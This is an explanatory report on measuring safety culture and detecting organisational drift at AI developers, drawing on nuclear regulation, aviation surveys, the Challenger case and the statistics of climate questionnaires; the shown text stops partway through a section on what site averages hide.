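# Measuring Safety Culture at AI Developers with Instruments from Nuclear Power and Aviation

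## What is safety culture, and what would drift at an AI developer look like?

Safety culture is the shared values and habits that determine how an organisation treats safety when it conflicts with other goals. The idea began in nuclear power and later spread to aviation and other hazardous industries. Regulators and researchers in these industries try to measure it with lists of traits, staff questionnaires, inspection findings and counts of voluntary safety reports. They hope to catch drift, a gradual move toward less safe practice in steps that each seem normal to the people taking them. Drift is also a concern at AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These companies compete hard and release models quickly, and outsiders see little of how they decide that a model is safe enough.

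The term "safety culture" dates from 1986, when the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), used it in a report on that April's Chernobyl reactor accident but left its meaning open. In IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), INSAG defined it as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, that give nuclear safety issues, as an overriding priority, "the attention warranted by their significance". INSAG expected everyone in the industry to reply that they already did all this. It also acknowledged that attitudes are intangible, so it looked for the tangible signs they produce. Later instruments also infer attitudes from visible signs.

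The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, uses a plainer definition. Its *Safety Culture Policy Statement* (2011) defines nuclear safety culture as the core values and behaviours that result when leaders and individuals commit together "to emphasize safety over competing goals" to protect people and the environment. The statement also lists nine traits, which matter most when safety conflicts with production, schedule or cost. Almost any organisation will look safe without such a conflict, so its culture shows in situations such as when a bad test result would delay a launch.

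Production pressure is pressure from schedules, costs or competitors to put output ahead of safety. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) recounts how the Chernobyl plant, under this pressure, postponed a planned safety test for many hours so that nearby factories would have the power to meet their end-of-quarter quotas. The test fell to a late shift that did not recognise the hazard the delay had created.

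### Culture and climate

A questionnaire measures safety culture only indirectly, through safety climate, which is what staff say at one moment about how their organisation treats safety. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Future Aviation Safety Culture* (2024), a paper from the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, compares climate to mood and culture to personality. Climate can worsen in the week after an incident and recover the next week without any change in the underlying culture.

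The usual account of what lies deeper comes from Edgar Schein, who studied organisations at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Schein (1983), in *Organizational Culture*, separated three levels. The first is visible artifacts, such as documents, office layout and everyday behaviour, which are easy to collect but hard to interpret. The second is the values people state when asked why they act as they do. The third and deepest is assumptions, which begin as values that someone proposed and others could dispute. If acting on such a value works often enough, the group stops noticing that it believes it. Schein's sign that an outsider has found an assumption is that insiders refuse to discuss it, or treat the question as ignorant or mad.

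At a hypothetical AI developer, the published safety policy is an artifact, and "we would delay a launch for safety" is a stated value. The underlying assumption might be that engineers can always fix a flaw after release, because so far they always have. This assumption would not appear in any policy document, and few employees would think to mention it in a survey.

Stated values also need careful interpretation because they may be rationalisations or hopes for the future, as Schein (2010) warned in *The Three Levels of Culture*. Hewlett-Packard, for example, praised teamwork, but engineers in its computer division learned that they had to be competitive and political to get ahead. Schein classed climate as an artifact, a product of the culture rather than the culture itself.

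A climate survey can still expose a gap between what leaders say they value and what staff see. The US National Academies' *Safety Culture and Its Assessment* (2022) describes a survey that the Federal Aviation Administration ran among about 7,000 safety staff in late 2019, after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Nearly half of those who replied disagreed that the agency based its safety decisions on data regardless of outside pressure. Only about a quarter of the staff replied, so the figure can't be generalized to the whole office. Long observation by a trained outsider gets closest to the assumptions, but it is slow, expensive and hard to repeat. The National Academies therefore recommend a mix of methods, and note that researchers have not agreed on which concepts of culture to measure.

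### How organisations drift

The best-known model of drift comes from the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes work as moving within a space that has three boundaries: economic failure, unacceptable workload and unsafe operation. Within that space, people are free to try shortcuts, and they keep the ones that work. Rasmussen compared these small variations to the movement of gas molecules. But managers press for lower costs and staff look for less effort, and both pressures push work toward the safety boundary. A safety campaign pushes it back only for as long as someone keeps the campaign going.

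Layers of protection make drift hard to see. A hazardous plant has several defences, so when someone weakens one of them, nothing happens and the shortcut looks harmless. How close one team is to causing an accident then depends on how much other teams have already weakened the other defences. Rasmussen traced this pattern in the capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge in Belgium, where the people responsible for cargo, passengers, scheduling and docking had each saved time or money in their own area, and none of them could see the combined effect.

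Rasmussen based this picture largely on accidents, and studying accidents misses the companies that drifted the same way without having one, or that noticed and moved back. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem*, a later simulation study, turned the picture into a working model and reproduced the drift. This tests whether the logic is consistent, but a simulation cannot show how often real organisations behave this way.

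The sociologist Diane Vaughan used the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 to show how the process Rasmussen described looks to the people inside it. Rubber seals called O-rings kept hot gas from escaping between segments of the shuttle's booster rockets. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against launching below 53°F. Their managers overruled them, NASA launched at 36°F, and seven people died. Vaughan went to the archives expecting to find misconduct.

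Vaughan (1997), in *Targets for Firefighting Safety*, found years of orderly paperwork in the archives. She reported that NASA's managers had followed every launch rule, and that the engineers who objected the night before the Challenger launch had themselves recommended earlier flights with damaged O-rings. She called the process the normalisation of deviance: people first take something as a sign of danger, analyse it, and then reclassify it as acceptable. The first acceptance mattered most because it became the precedent for the rest. In January 1985, a launch after three freezing nights produced the worst damage yet, but the engineers thought such cold was unlikely to recur and did not hurry to collect temperature data. By the middle of that year, the O-rings were eroding on every flight. The engineers had predicted erosion, so its regularity reassured them. On production pressure, Vaughan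 wrote, "No one had to tell them the schedule was important; they knew."

Seventeen years later, NASA lost the shuttle Columbia after a piece of insulating foam broke its wing at launch. Vaughan (2006), in *NASA Revisited*, found the same pattern behind this loss. Foam had struck the shuttle on every mission, and NASA had repeatedly classed it as an acceptable risk. The agency had already been through a famous inquiry into the same failure, which suggests that knowing about normalisation gives limited protection against it.

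Drift is hard to measure with a questionnaire because staff who sincerely believe that current practice is safe will give it a high score, whether the organisation is healthy or drifting. Asking whether practice is "normal" is even less useful, because the staff's idea of normal has shifted along with the practice. Kroll and colleagues' account of Challenger puts more emphasis on engineers who warned repeatedly but did not prevail because of pressure. A confidential survey would have had a good chance of finding such people.

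According to Vaughan, some engineers had deep concerns by 1985, yet their formal recommendations still called the boosters an acceptable risk. A survey of the engineers that year might have caught doubts that the official documents missed, but a few years earlier it would probably have found them content. An assessor therefore needs some evidence that does not depend on opinion, and a baseline from before the drift began to compare it with.

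### What drift could look like at an AI developer

Kroll and colleagues apply lessons from past disasters to AI development. The symptoms they list include rapid model cycles, test versions that customers come to rely on as infrastructure, and safety reviewers with no power to stop a release. They argue by analogy and do not count how often these symptoms occur inside companies. The four forms of drift below likewise illustrate what someone could observe.

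The simplest sign of drift is shorter testing before release. An observer could log the days between a model's completion and its launch, and the tests planned and completed. In a naval precedent described by Kroll and colleagues, the US Navy cut safety-critical work from the overhaul of the submarine USS Scorpion to get it back to sea sooner, and the submarine was later lost. The number of days alone can mislead, because a team that automates its tests may do in three days what used to take thirty. Dropped tests are better evidence, as are launches that go ahead before anyone has read the results.

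Exceptions that become routine are the closest parallel to the O-ring story. Suppose a developer requires a finished safety review before every launch. One launch goes ahead without it, for a sensible reason, and nothing bad follows. The next team to ask for an exception cites the first, and by the fifth nobody asks for a reason. An observer could count the exceptions per release and note how many cite an earlier one. But this count can mislead, because once exceptions are common enough, someone may rewrite the rule to match the practice. The count would then fall to zero even though teams still launch without finished reviews.

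Softened commitments are the form of drift that outsiders can track most easily, because they only need to compare successive versions of a published safety policy. For example, "will" may become "intends to", or a promise of outside review may lose its deadline. Some of these changes are reasonable, because the developer may have learned that a rule did no good. Timing helps tell the cases apart, since loosening a commitment just as it is about to delay a product is more suspicious than revising it when no release is near.

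Concerns that staff no longer raise are the hardest to observe, because a drop in complaints may mean either fewer problems or a chilling effect, in which staff hold back because they expect retaliation or expect to be ignored. A warning can also disappear after someone has raised it. At Silicon Valley Bank, as Kroll and colleagues recount, an internal stress test showed the danger of rising interest rates, and the risk department responded by changing the assumptions in its model. The bank collapsed about two and a half years later. An observer at an AI developer would want to know how many concerns staff raised and what happened to each. Staff accounts give outsiders some of this information.

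### Leading indicators and how to read a correlation

All four forms are candidates for leading indicators, which change before safety gets worse. Lagging indicators, such as accident rates, change afterwards. Where the worst accidents are rare, lagging indicators can look excellent until a major accident occurs. The National Academies see promise in safety culture assessments as leading indicators, but caution that most of the supporting research concerns injuries to individual workers rather than major accidents.

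Calling a measure "leading" is a claim that it predicts later outcomes, which has to be tested. Researchers test its predictive validity, which is how closely scores taken now go with outcomes recorded later. They usually report this as a correlation coefficient, *r*, which runs from −1 to +1. To calculate it, they work out how many standard deviations (the usual unit of spread) each organisation's survey score and later number of incidents are above or below average. They multiply the two figures for each organisation, and *r* is the average of those products. When high scores tend to go with few incidents, *r* is negative. At −1 the organisations would lie exactly on a falling straight line, and at 0 there is no straight-line relation.

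Squaring *r* gives the share of variance (the square of the standard deviation) that the two measures have in common. If *r* = −0.3, survey scores would account for 9% of the variance in incidents across organisations, since (−0.3)² = 0.09. The other 91% would be associated with other factors, including equipment, luck and measurement error. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 60 of every 100 organisations with above-average scores would have fewer incidents than average, compared with 50 if scores and incidents were unrelated.

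A regulator with a hundred plants could use a predictive advantage of that size to decide which to inspect first, but it is weak evidence for judging a single company. A correlation across many organisations also describes how they differ, whereas drift is a change within one of them. Even if organisations with lower scores tend to have worse safety outcomes, a fall in one company's score need not mean that its own outcomes will worsen.

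## What do the nuclear frameworks ask an assessor to look for?

Anyone testing whether a weak safety culture leads to accidents must first decide which signs of weakness to record. The US nuclear industry and its regulator have agreed on a list of traits that describe a healthy organisation. The regulator's inspectors record faults, ask what caused them, and look for causes that recur, rather than scoring plants against the list. Britain's nuclear regulator instead offers plants a questionnaire.

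### The nine traits

The NRC's 2011 policy statement names nine traits of a positive safety culture, and the NRC attaches a behaviour to each.

| Trait | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Leadership safety values and actions | Leaders show their commitment to safety in what they decide and do |
| Problem identification and resolution | Staff promptly identify, fully evaluate and correct issues that could affect safety, in proportion to their significance |
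| Personal accountability | Everyone takes personal responsibility for safety |
| Work processes | The organisation plans and controls work so as to maintain safety |
| Continuous learning | The organisation seeks out ways to learn about safety and acts on them |
| Environment for raising concerns | Staff can speak up about safety without expecting to be punished, bullied or treated unfairly for it |
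| Effective safety communication | Communications keep a focus on safety |
| Respectful work environment | Trust and respect run through the organisation |
| Questioning attitude | People avoid complacency and keep challenging existing conditions, to find discrepancies that might lead to error |

According to the NRC's *Final Safety Culture Policy Statement* (2011), most of the list was negotiated at a workshop in February 2010, where reactor operators, medical and industrial users of radioactive material, and members of the public agreed on every trait except the last. NRC staff wanted the list to address complacency, and they added the last trait, "questioning attitude", after a study by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the US industry's own safety body, found strong support for it among plant staff.

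INPO had already published a list, *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture*, in 2004, in response to the discovery of severe corrosion at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio. From 2009 the industry used those principles to monitor itself. NRC inspectors meanwhile used a different set of labels for weaknesses at plants. Plant managers therefore had to deal with several vocabularies for much the same thing, and the industry asked for a single one.

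The NRC published its *Safety Culture Common Language* in 2014 after four public workshops. Panellists from the regulator and the industry sorted the terms from the existing lists under the NRC's nine traits. They judged decision making to be equally important and added it as a tenth. INPO's 2004 principles had already called for decisions that put safety first. The panellists then divided the ten traits into 40 attributes and wrote examples for each. INPO published the same language as *Traits of a Healthy Nuclear Safety Culture*, so its ten traits are the NRC's nine plus decision making.

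The examples are more useful to an assessor than the traits. "Communications keep a focus on safety" mostly repeats the name of its trait. In its examples, the NRC expects managers to consider whether disciplining someone will discourage others from speaking up, and executives to evaluate how postponed work affects safety. It also expects a plant to keep temporary modifications few and to put off repairs as little as possible. An assessor can check these against disciplinary files and maintenance records, and a growing backlog of postponed repairs is evidence of drift that does not depend on anyone's opinion. Other examples, such as "Leaders motivate others to practice positive safety culture behaviors," depend almost entirely on judgement.

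### A policy that no one has to follow

The policy statement is not a regulation, and the NRC acknowledges that it cannot enforce the statement against the companies it licenses. The NRC also wrote that it "will not monitor or trend values" and left that to each organisation. In a brochure issued the same month, it said that it does not monitor or trend the traits either, and that they were not developed for inspection. It can, however, track performance, such as whether a plant meets its requirements, and poor performance may point to a problem in the culture.

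The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that follows nuclear safety, thought this policy far too weak. In *NRC and Safety Culture*, Lochbaum (2014) pointed out that the policy requires nothing, so a plant with none of the nine traits is as acceptable to the regulator as a plant with all of them.

In the statement, the NRC gave two reasons for not writing a rule. The policy covers hospitals, industrial radiographers, research reactors and fuel factories as well as power plants, and putting it into practice would be harder in some of these places than in others. The commissioners also believed that a policy statement would engage these organisations better than a rule, though they kept the option of writing one later. The variety of licensees is a fair argument against a single rule for all of them, but it does not explain why the NRC could not write one for power reactors alone,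 which are few, similar to one another and already under constant inspection.

Lochbaum is right about the policy statement, but the NRC can act on a poor culture at a power plant through the Reactor Oversight Process, which it has used to oversee working reactors since 2000. After Davis-Besse, it revised the process to give inspectors a better chance of noticing weaknesses in culture.

### From a closed valve to a cross-cutting issue

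Suppose a maintenance crew skips a step in its written procedure and leaves a valve closed on a backup cooling pump. An inspector finds the valve closed a week later.

Under the NRC's *Issue Screening* (2026), the inspector asks whether the plant failed to meet a legal requirement or a standard it had set for itself, and whether it could reasonably have foreseen and prevented the failure. If both are true and the failure is more than minor, it becomes a finding. The NRC then colour-codes the finding by safety significance: Green for very low, White for low, Yellow for moderate and Red for high.

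The inspector also looks for the organisational weakness behind the finding. The NRC groups these weaknesses into three cross-cutting areas: human performance, problem identification and resolution, and the safety-conscious work environment (whether staff feel free to raise concerns). Until May 2026 the inspector also chose a narrower label, called a cross-cutting aspect, from a list of 23. For the closed valve, the label would probably have been failure to follow procedures. The weakness has to reflect how the plant works now, which normally means the fault occurred within the past three years. If the plant had fixed its training before anyone found the valve, so that a similar mistake was no longer likely, the inspector could leave the finding out of the count.

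One skipped step shows little about a culture, so the NRC looks for repeated findings, which it calls a theme. Under the rules of about 2011, four or more findings with the same aspect within 12 months made a theme. The NRC changed the thresholds in 2015 and again in May 2026. Under the current rules, set out in the NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026), inspectors label each finding only by its area. A theme requires at least 20 findings in human performance, or 12 in problem identification and resolution, at one site within 12 months.

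The two rules can lead to opposite conclusions about the same plant. Ten findings in a year that all came from crews ignoring procedures would have been well over the old threshold but fall far short of the new one. Twenty findings with many unrelated causes now make a theme, but might not have in 2011. Inspectors may still consult the old list of aspects when they choose an area, but they no longer count findings by aspect.

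Mirela Gavrilas, then the NRC's most senior staff official, made the case for the change in *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process* (2025). She argued that cutting the choice from 23 labels to three would reduce subjectivity and save the time that inspectors and plants spent settling on the best label. Two inspectors who disagree about whether a crew was careless or badly trained can still agree that the problem was human performance. But a plant manager who learns only that the site has a human performance problem does not know which of the two to fix.

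The commissioners approved the change in January 2026, but *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2026) records that they also told staff to re-evaluate the thresholds or propose another objective way to identify a theme. The NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2026) shows that three of the five commissioners had voted against some part of the wider package. One commissioner wrote in a published vote sheet that the programme was "too subjective" even with the proposed change, but did not want to abolish it, because no other part of reactor oversight captures anything about safety culture.

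In a separate decision in March 2026, the commissioners voted for a leaner inspection programme, which will probably push the counts down further. According to the NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), this and related changes cut routine inspection hours by 38%, and a new way of assessing significance will mean fewer documented findings of very low significance. The NRC justifies the changes by arguing that plants have performed better since 2000 and that some inspections took a lot of time and found very little.

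But themes depend on those minor findings. Gavrilas counted only 84 findings above Green at all US reactors from 2015 to 2024, so nearly all of the 20 findings needed for a human performance theme would have to be Green. If inspectors spend fewer hours on site and write up fewer Green findings, a plant's count will fall even if its staff behave as before. An analyst who compared 2025 with 2027 could easily mistake the drop for an improvement in culture.

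The process is also slow. Twice a year, the NRC looks for themes in the previous 12 months of findings and reports any in a letter to the plant. If the same theme appears in three letters in a row, which takes about a year, the NRC opens a cross-cutting issue, a formal notice of concern. If the issue is still open at the next review, the NRC may ask for a written response, a meeting or an assessment of the plant's safety culture. A request for an assessment can therefore come about 18 months after the first letter, which itself covers a year of findings. If the problem persists after that, senior officials may meet the company's board.

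### What a poor finding leads to

A cross-cutting issue does not by itself move a plant into a stricter category of oversight. The NRC places each plant in one of five oversight columns based on the colours of its findings and its performance indicators, which are figures that plants report every quarter. White results put a plant in Column 2, and one Yellow result puts it in Column 3. A Red result or several Yellow ones put it in Column 4, and a plant in Column 5 is not allowed to operate.

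The NRC starts asking formally about culture at Column 3, where it expects the company to determine whether weaknesses in its safety culture caused the problem or contributed significantly to it. If the company misses a weakness that inspectors can see, the NRC may request an independent culture assessment. These independent assessors may still work for the company, as long as they have no authority over the areas they examine. In Column 4, the NRC expects a third-party assessment by people from outside the company. Its inspectors then either assess the culture themselves or check the outside team's work and methods closely enough to rely on its results.

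Few plants get that far. Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report* lists 90 of the 95 US reactors in the top category for 2025 and the other five in the second. Gavrilas reported that only two plants had moved into Column 3 since 2016. The assessments therefore come after a serious failure, which makes them a poor early warning.

The 2026 rules also ended the practice of moving a plant to Column 3 after three White results in the same area of performance. A drifting organisation might well produce a string of modest failures like these, so the old rule had some value in principle, but no plant had reached Column 3 that way since 2015. A White finding that the plant identified itself also no longer counts toward its column. This may help reporting culture, because a company has less reason to avoid looking for its own faults.

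The NRC needs much less evidence to identify a theme when workers seem afraid to raise safety concerns. A single relevant finding is enough if it affects more than one person. Serious enforcement action over discrimination is also enough, as is a chilling effect letter, which the NRC sends to warn a company that its staff may be reluctant to raise concerns. The NRC looks back over 18 months for these signs instead of 12. It also gives the plant longer to recover, and normally opens a cross-cutting issue only if the theme persists into a fourth review.

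The NRC usually sends these letters after receiving allegations, which are safety concerns that have been reported to it but not yet proved or disproved. *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture* (Lochbaum, 2017) collects the main cases. At San Onofre in California, allegations rose sharply, and nearly a quarter of the workers the NRC interviewed believed managers would retaliate against anyone who took concerns to the agency. The NRC sent its letter in March 2010. Six years later, it wrote to the owner of Watts Bar in Tennessee after several control room operators alleged that managers were basing decisions on the schedule rather than on safety, which is known as production pressure.

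Sometimes the NRC does more than send a letter. After a supervisor at the South Texas Project retaliated against four workers, the NRC ordered the owner to assess the plant's safety culture periodically and to use employees' views when appraising their supervisors. It also fined the owner of the Millstone plant in Connecticut for individual acts of retaliation. So although a plant does not have to show any of the nine traits, the NRC can penalize its owner for suppressing concerns.

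Lochbaum judged these interventions successful and lasting. Several of the plants later had safety problems again, but he attributed those to poor maintenance, deficient procedures and failing equipment rather than culture. That distinction is hard to maintain because the NRC's own safety culture traits include how an organisation plans and controls its work. He also had no comparison group of similar plants where the NRC had not intervened. He has better support for his observation that the owners had all the information the NRC had, and more, but did not act on it until the NRC stepped in.

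### INPO's evaluations

The US nuclear industry also evaluates its own plants. It founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident. About every two years, INPO sends a team to evaluate each plant. The team includes experienced staff from other companies' plants, who can recognize when a control room crew is cutting corners. INPO rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5 and reports its findings to the company's executives. The industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, takes the ratings into account when it sets premiums.

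INPO keeps the ratings and reports confidential. This probably makes plant staff more candid with the team than they would be with a regulator that publishes its findings. Confidentiality also makes it very hard for outsiders to check whether plants had low ratings before they had trouble, and the public cannot tell when a plant's rating has dropped.

### The British questionnaire

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) commissioned the Nuclear Industry Safety Culture Inventory, a survey, from researchers at Alliance Manchester Business School. ONR's *A Practical Guide for Enhancing Safety Culture* (2026), reissued in July, explains how to use it. A plant's first survey has 60 questions and takes about 20 minutes, and later ones can use 30 or 15 questions. The questions cover six dimensions, which ONR divides into 15 parts. The researchers first tried the survey on 3,480 workers at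 15 British nuclear organisations. Higher scores are better, and those organisations' averages serve as the benchmark.

| Dimension | Parts, with the industry average for each |
|---|---|
| Senior leadership | Communication 3.99, consistency 3.79, openness 4.09 |
| Line management | Communication 4.16, consistency 4.42, openness 4.21 |
| Immersion | Feeling valued 3.75, absence of disengagement 4.14 |
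| Accountability | Presence of accountability 3.65, just culture 3.64 |
| Challenge | Questioning attitude 4.41, sensitivity to weak signals 4.53 |
| Reporting | Feeling safe 4.00, confidence 3.64, informed compliance 4.26 |

Much of this overlaps with the American traits, but the survey separates some things that the NRC's list combines. The NRC refers to "leaders", while ONR asks about senior leaders and line managers separately because staff see them differently. Workers did score their line managers as much more consistent than senior leaders. ONR warns that senior leaders can undermine a good supervisor's influence on a team.

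The reporting scores show that workers felt fairly safe making a report but were less confident that anyone would act on it. ONR suggests that a sense of futility may be the main barrier to reporting. If so, promising not to punish people who report would do little good at such a plant, and managers would do better to tell each person what happened to their report.

Workers rated their own vigilance highest, which ONR interprets as a strength of the industry. It may be one, but people can feel vigilant about a warning sign they have come to accept, as NASA's engineers did with the O-rings. The vigilance score is therefore less trustworthy than the confidence score, for which workers described how others respond to them.

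For each of the 15 parts, ONR advises an organisation to investigate if its score is at least one standard deviation below the industry average. For confidence in reporting, the average is 3.64 and the standard deviation is 0.32, so the threshold is 3.32. ONR estimates that this method identifies roughly the lowest 15%, or about two organisations in a sample of 15. It warns against applying the same threshold to small teams, where one unhappy person can pull the average down. It also treats a low score as a reason to hold interviews and focus groups rather than as a conclusion.

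ONR ties the six dimensions to legal duties more closely than the NRC ties its traits to any rule. British nuclear sites operate under binding licence conditions, one of which requires them to have arrangements for dealing with incidents. ONR argues that a site cannot show these arrangements work if its staff are afraid to raise concerns or think doing so is pointless.

A benchmark based on other companies can miss drift that affects the whole industry. If commercial pressure made every operator's practices less safe at once, each would stay close to the industry average and none would cross the threshold. ONR plans to update the benchmark as more results come in, so the standard would fall along with the scores. Comparing an organisation's scores with its own earlier ones avoids this problem, and ONR considers a series of surveys far more powerful than a single one.

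## How does a safety climate survey turn answers into a score?

ONR's questionnaire belongs to a family of surveys that began in 1980, when the psychologist Dov Zohar tested a 40-question survey of safety climate in 20 Israeli factories. He wanted to know how important workers thought safe conduct was in their jobs. The questions covered eight topics, including managers' attitudes to safety, the effect of the required work pace, the standing of the safety officer, and whether working safely helped anyone get promoted.

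*Organizational Climate and Safety* (2011), in the International Labour Organization's Encyclopaedia, describes how Zohar checked the results. He surveyed 20 production workers in each factory and compared the factories' scores with rankings by safety inspectors, who had ranked factories within each industry by their safety practices and accident-prevention programmes. Factories with higher scores tended to rank higher, so workers and inspectors broadly agreed about which factories took safety seriously, though both could have been wrong about which would have accidents.

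Later designers have mostly followed the same steps: write statements, ask people how much they agree, group the statements by the pattern of answers, and average the answers. A survey of American nuclear plants shows each step in detail.

### Writing the statements

*Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) describes an online survey that staff at 63 of the 65 US nuclear power sites answered in the summer of 2010. Two of the researchers worked for the NRC and the third for INPO, which owned the data. The survey's designers drafted 110 statements from INPO's 2004 principles, IAEA guidance, the NRC's inspection programme, earlier surveys and the advice of industry experts. They invited about 100 randomly chosen people at each site and received usable answers from an average of 46 per site.

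Respondents rated each statement on a seven-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", or chose "do not know". One statement was "At this station, nuclear safety takes priority over production goals". Another was that they were not afraid to tell their supervisor about their own mistakes.

Small differences in wording can make a statement nearly useless. Almost everyone agreed with "It is my responsibility to raise nuclear safety concerns", and the three statements of this type averaged 6.54 out of 7. Morrow and colleagues suggest that people answer more generously about their own attitudes than about their co-workers or their employer. A statement that nearly everyone endorses can't be used to tell a good plant from a bad one, so survey designers learn more by asking what managers and colleagues do.

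Averaging answers on a scale from 1 to 7 also assumes that the step from "agree" to "strongly agree" is equal to the step from "neutral" to "somewhat agree". Guldenmund (2010), in *Understanding and Exploring Safety Culture*, doubts that the steps are equal and thinks this matters most in the small groups that make up a typical organisation. The average is also the same whether two people both answer 5 or one answers 7 and the other answers 3.

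### Grouping and cutting

Survey designers use factor analysis to group related statements. If people who agree that managers reward reporting also tend to agree that managers fund repairs, a single underlying opinion about management may explain both answers. Factor analysis looks for a small number of these underlying opinions, called factors, that would account for most of the correlations between answers. Each statement has a loading on each factor, which shows how strongly the two are related. The analyst then names each factor based on the statements with high loadings on it.

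Morrow and colleagues randomly split the respondents in half. In the first half they found nine factors, which accounted for 58% of the variance in the answers. They then cut 50 of the 110 statements, choosing ones that many people had skipped or answered "do not know", ones that correlated weakly with every other statement, and near-duplicates. They used the second half to test whether the remaining 60 fitted the same nine factors. The fit was good by one common measure, but by another it was 0.88, a little below the 0.90 that researchers usually want.

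Cutting statements makes the questionnaire shorter and more consistent, but it can remove useful ones. Only a few engineers may know whether the plant has let temporary repairs pile up, so most people would answer "do not know" to a statement about it. Guldenmund describes a related problem in organisations with two close-knit groups that hold opposite views. Answers may correlate strongly within each group but weakly across the whole organisation, so the statements that reveal the split contribute little to any factor. An analyst who keeps only the statements that correlate well may discard evidence that the workforce is divided.

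Researchers have not agreed on how many factors there are. Zohar had eight, but the ILO Encyclopaedia reports that an American team later found three using his questionnaire, and that a study of construction workers found two. *Safety Climate in High Safety Maturity Organisations*, which followed similar steps with 880 people at four large companies in Italy, arrived at eight dimensions and 60 statements. *Exploratory analysis of the safety climate and safety behavior relationship* suggests that such differences may come from how researchers write their questions, whom they ask and what they call the results. It argues that a factor should count as key only if it predicts actual safety performance.

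There is more agreement about management. Guldenmund found that the factors accounting for most of the variance usually concern organisation-wide matters, such as company policies and managers' commitment. He points out that a single company policy, on training for example, takes many different forms in particular jobs. Workers can therefore share a view of senior management while reporting very different things about their daily tasks.

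### Internal consistency

The next check is whether the statements in a group give consistent answers. The usual statistic is Cronbach's alpha, which normally runs from 0 to 1. If *n* statements have an average correlation of *r* with one another, and their answers are about equally spread out, then:

alpha = *nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

The nuclear survey's alpha was 0.98 for all 60 statements. Alpha rises with the number of statements, so this high value is partly due to the survey's length. Sixty statements reach 0.98 with an average correlation between statements of only about 0.45, and 0.96 with an average of 0.30. Three statements with an average correlation of 0.45 would have an alpha of about 0.71.

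A high alpha also does not show that the answers are true. If staff answered every question from a vague good impression of their managers, alpha would be very high. The nine factors in the nuclear survey may partly reflect such an impression, so the nine results a plant manager reads may be closer to one opinion than to nine separate findings. Across sites, the score for management commitment correlated at 0.93 with the score for decision-making and at 0.98 with the overall score.

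### Can one average stand for a whole site?

The analyst scores a site by averaging the scores of everyone who answered there. This makes sense only if people at the same site answer more alike than people at different sites. Otherwise the average would depend mostly on who happened to reply and very little on the site.

The test starts with a figure called *F*, which compares the differences between site averages with the differences between individuals at the same site. If the sites were all alike, *F* would be close to 1. In the nuclear survey, *F* was 3.71 for the overall score.

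From *F* and the number of respondents per site, *k*, the analyst can calculate two versions of the intraclass correlation (ICC). ICC(1) is the share of all the variance between individuals that goes with the site they work at:

ICC(1) = (*F* − 1) / (*F* + *k* − 1) = 2.71 / 48.71 ≈ 0.06

ICC(2) is the reliability of the site's average. It estimates how strongly the averages would correlate with those from a second sample of the same size at each site:

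ICC(2) = (*F* − 1) / *F* = 2.71 / 3.71 ≈ 0.73

Researchers usually want ICC(2) to be at least 0.70, so the overall score passes. A site's average can be fairly stable even though the site accounts for only about 6% of the differences between individuals. The other 94% comes from people's jobs, supervisors, temperaments and moods, and from chance. Those influences raise some people's answers and lower others', so they largely cancel out in an average, while the site's influence moves everyone's answers there in the same direction.

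If the total variance between individuals is set to 1, the site contributes 0.056 and everything else contributes 0.944. Averaging the scores of 46 people at one site divides the 0.944 by 46, which leaves about 0.021, but does not reduce the site's 0.056. The site therefore accounts for 0.056 out of 0.077, or about 73% of the variance in the averages.

ICC(2), the reliability of a site's average score, depends heavily on how many people answer. It would fall to about 0.64 with 30 respondents per site and to about 0.37 with ten. A small team's score can therefore change a good deal just because different people replied.

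The separate factors are less reliable than the overall score. The table shows the results of applying the same formula to the *F* values Morrow and colleagues published.

| Factor | Statements | Alpha | Average (out of 7) | ICC(2) from *F* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management commitment to safety | 20 | 0.96 | 5.07 | 0.80 |
| Willingness to raise concerns | 6 | 0.90 | 5.81 | 0.51 |
| Decision-making | 5 | 0.88 | 5.98 | 0.70 |
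| Supervisor responsibility for safety | 6 | 0.88 | 5.63 | 0.55 |
| Questioning attitude | 6 | 0.85 | 5.93 | 0.62 |
| Safety communication | 7 | 0.87 | 5.78 | 0.65 |
| Personal responsibility for safety | 3 | 0.77 | 6.54 | 0.30 |
| Prioritising safety | 4 | 0.83 | 5.98 | 0.68 |
| Training quality | 3 | 0.78 | 5.75 | 0.42 |
| **All statements** | **60** | **0.98** | **5.61** | **0.73** |

Morrow and colleagues report that four of the nine factors passed 0.70 at every site, so they probably calculated the figure separately for each site. With the formula used here, only management commitment clearly passes 0.70, and decision-making is at about 0.70. Willingness to raise concerns, the factor that an assessor worried about a chilling effect would most want to measure, reaches only 0.51. A site would need about 100 respondents, more than twice as many as it had, to reach 0.70 on that factor.

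Reliability also depends on which organisations the researcher compares, because similar organisations are harder to tell apart, even with a good questionnaire. The ILO Encyclopaedia reports a later calculation that put the reliability of Zohar's factory averages at 0.98. With 20 workers per factory, the factory would account for about 72% of the differences between individuals, compared with 6% in the nuclear survey. Zohar's factories used very different technologies, whereas American nuclear plants do similar work under the same regulator and learn from the same industry body.

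### What the average hides

A site can pass the ICC test even if some respondents disagree with the rest. Suppose 40 of a plant's 46 respondents average 6, while the other six, all control room operators, average 2 because they think managers put the schedule first. The plant would score 5.48, only slightly below the industry average of 5.61. That score alone would not show that the people running the reactor were alarmed.

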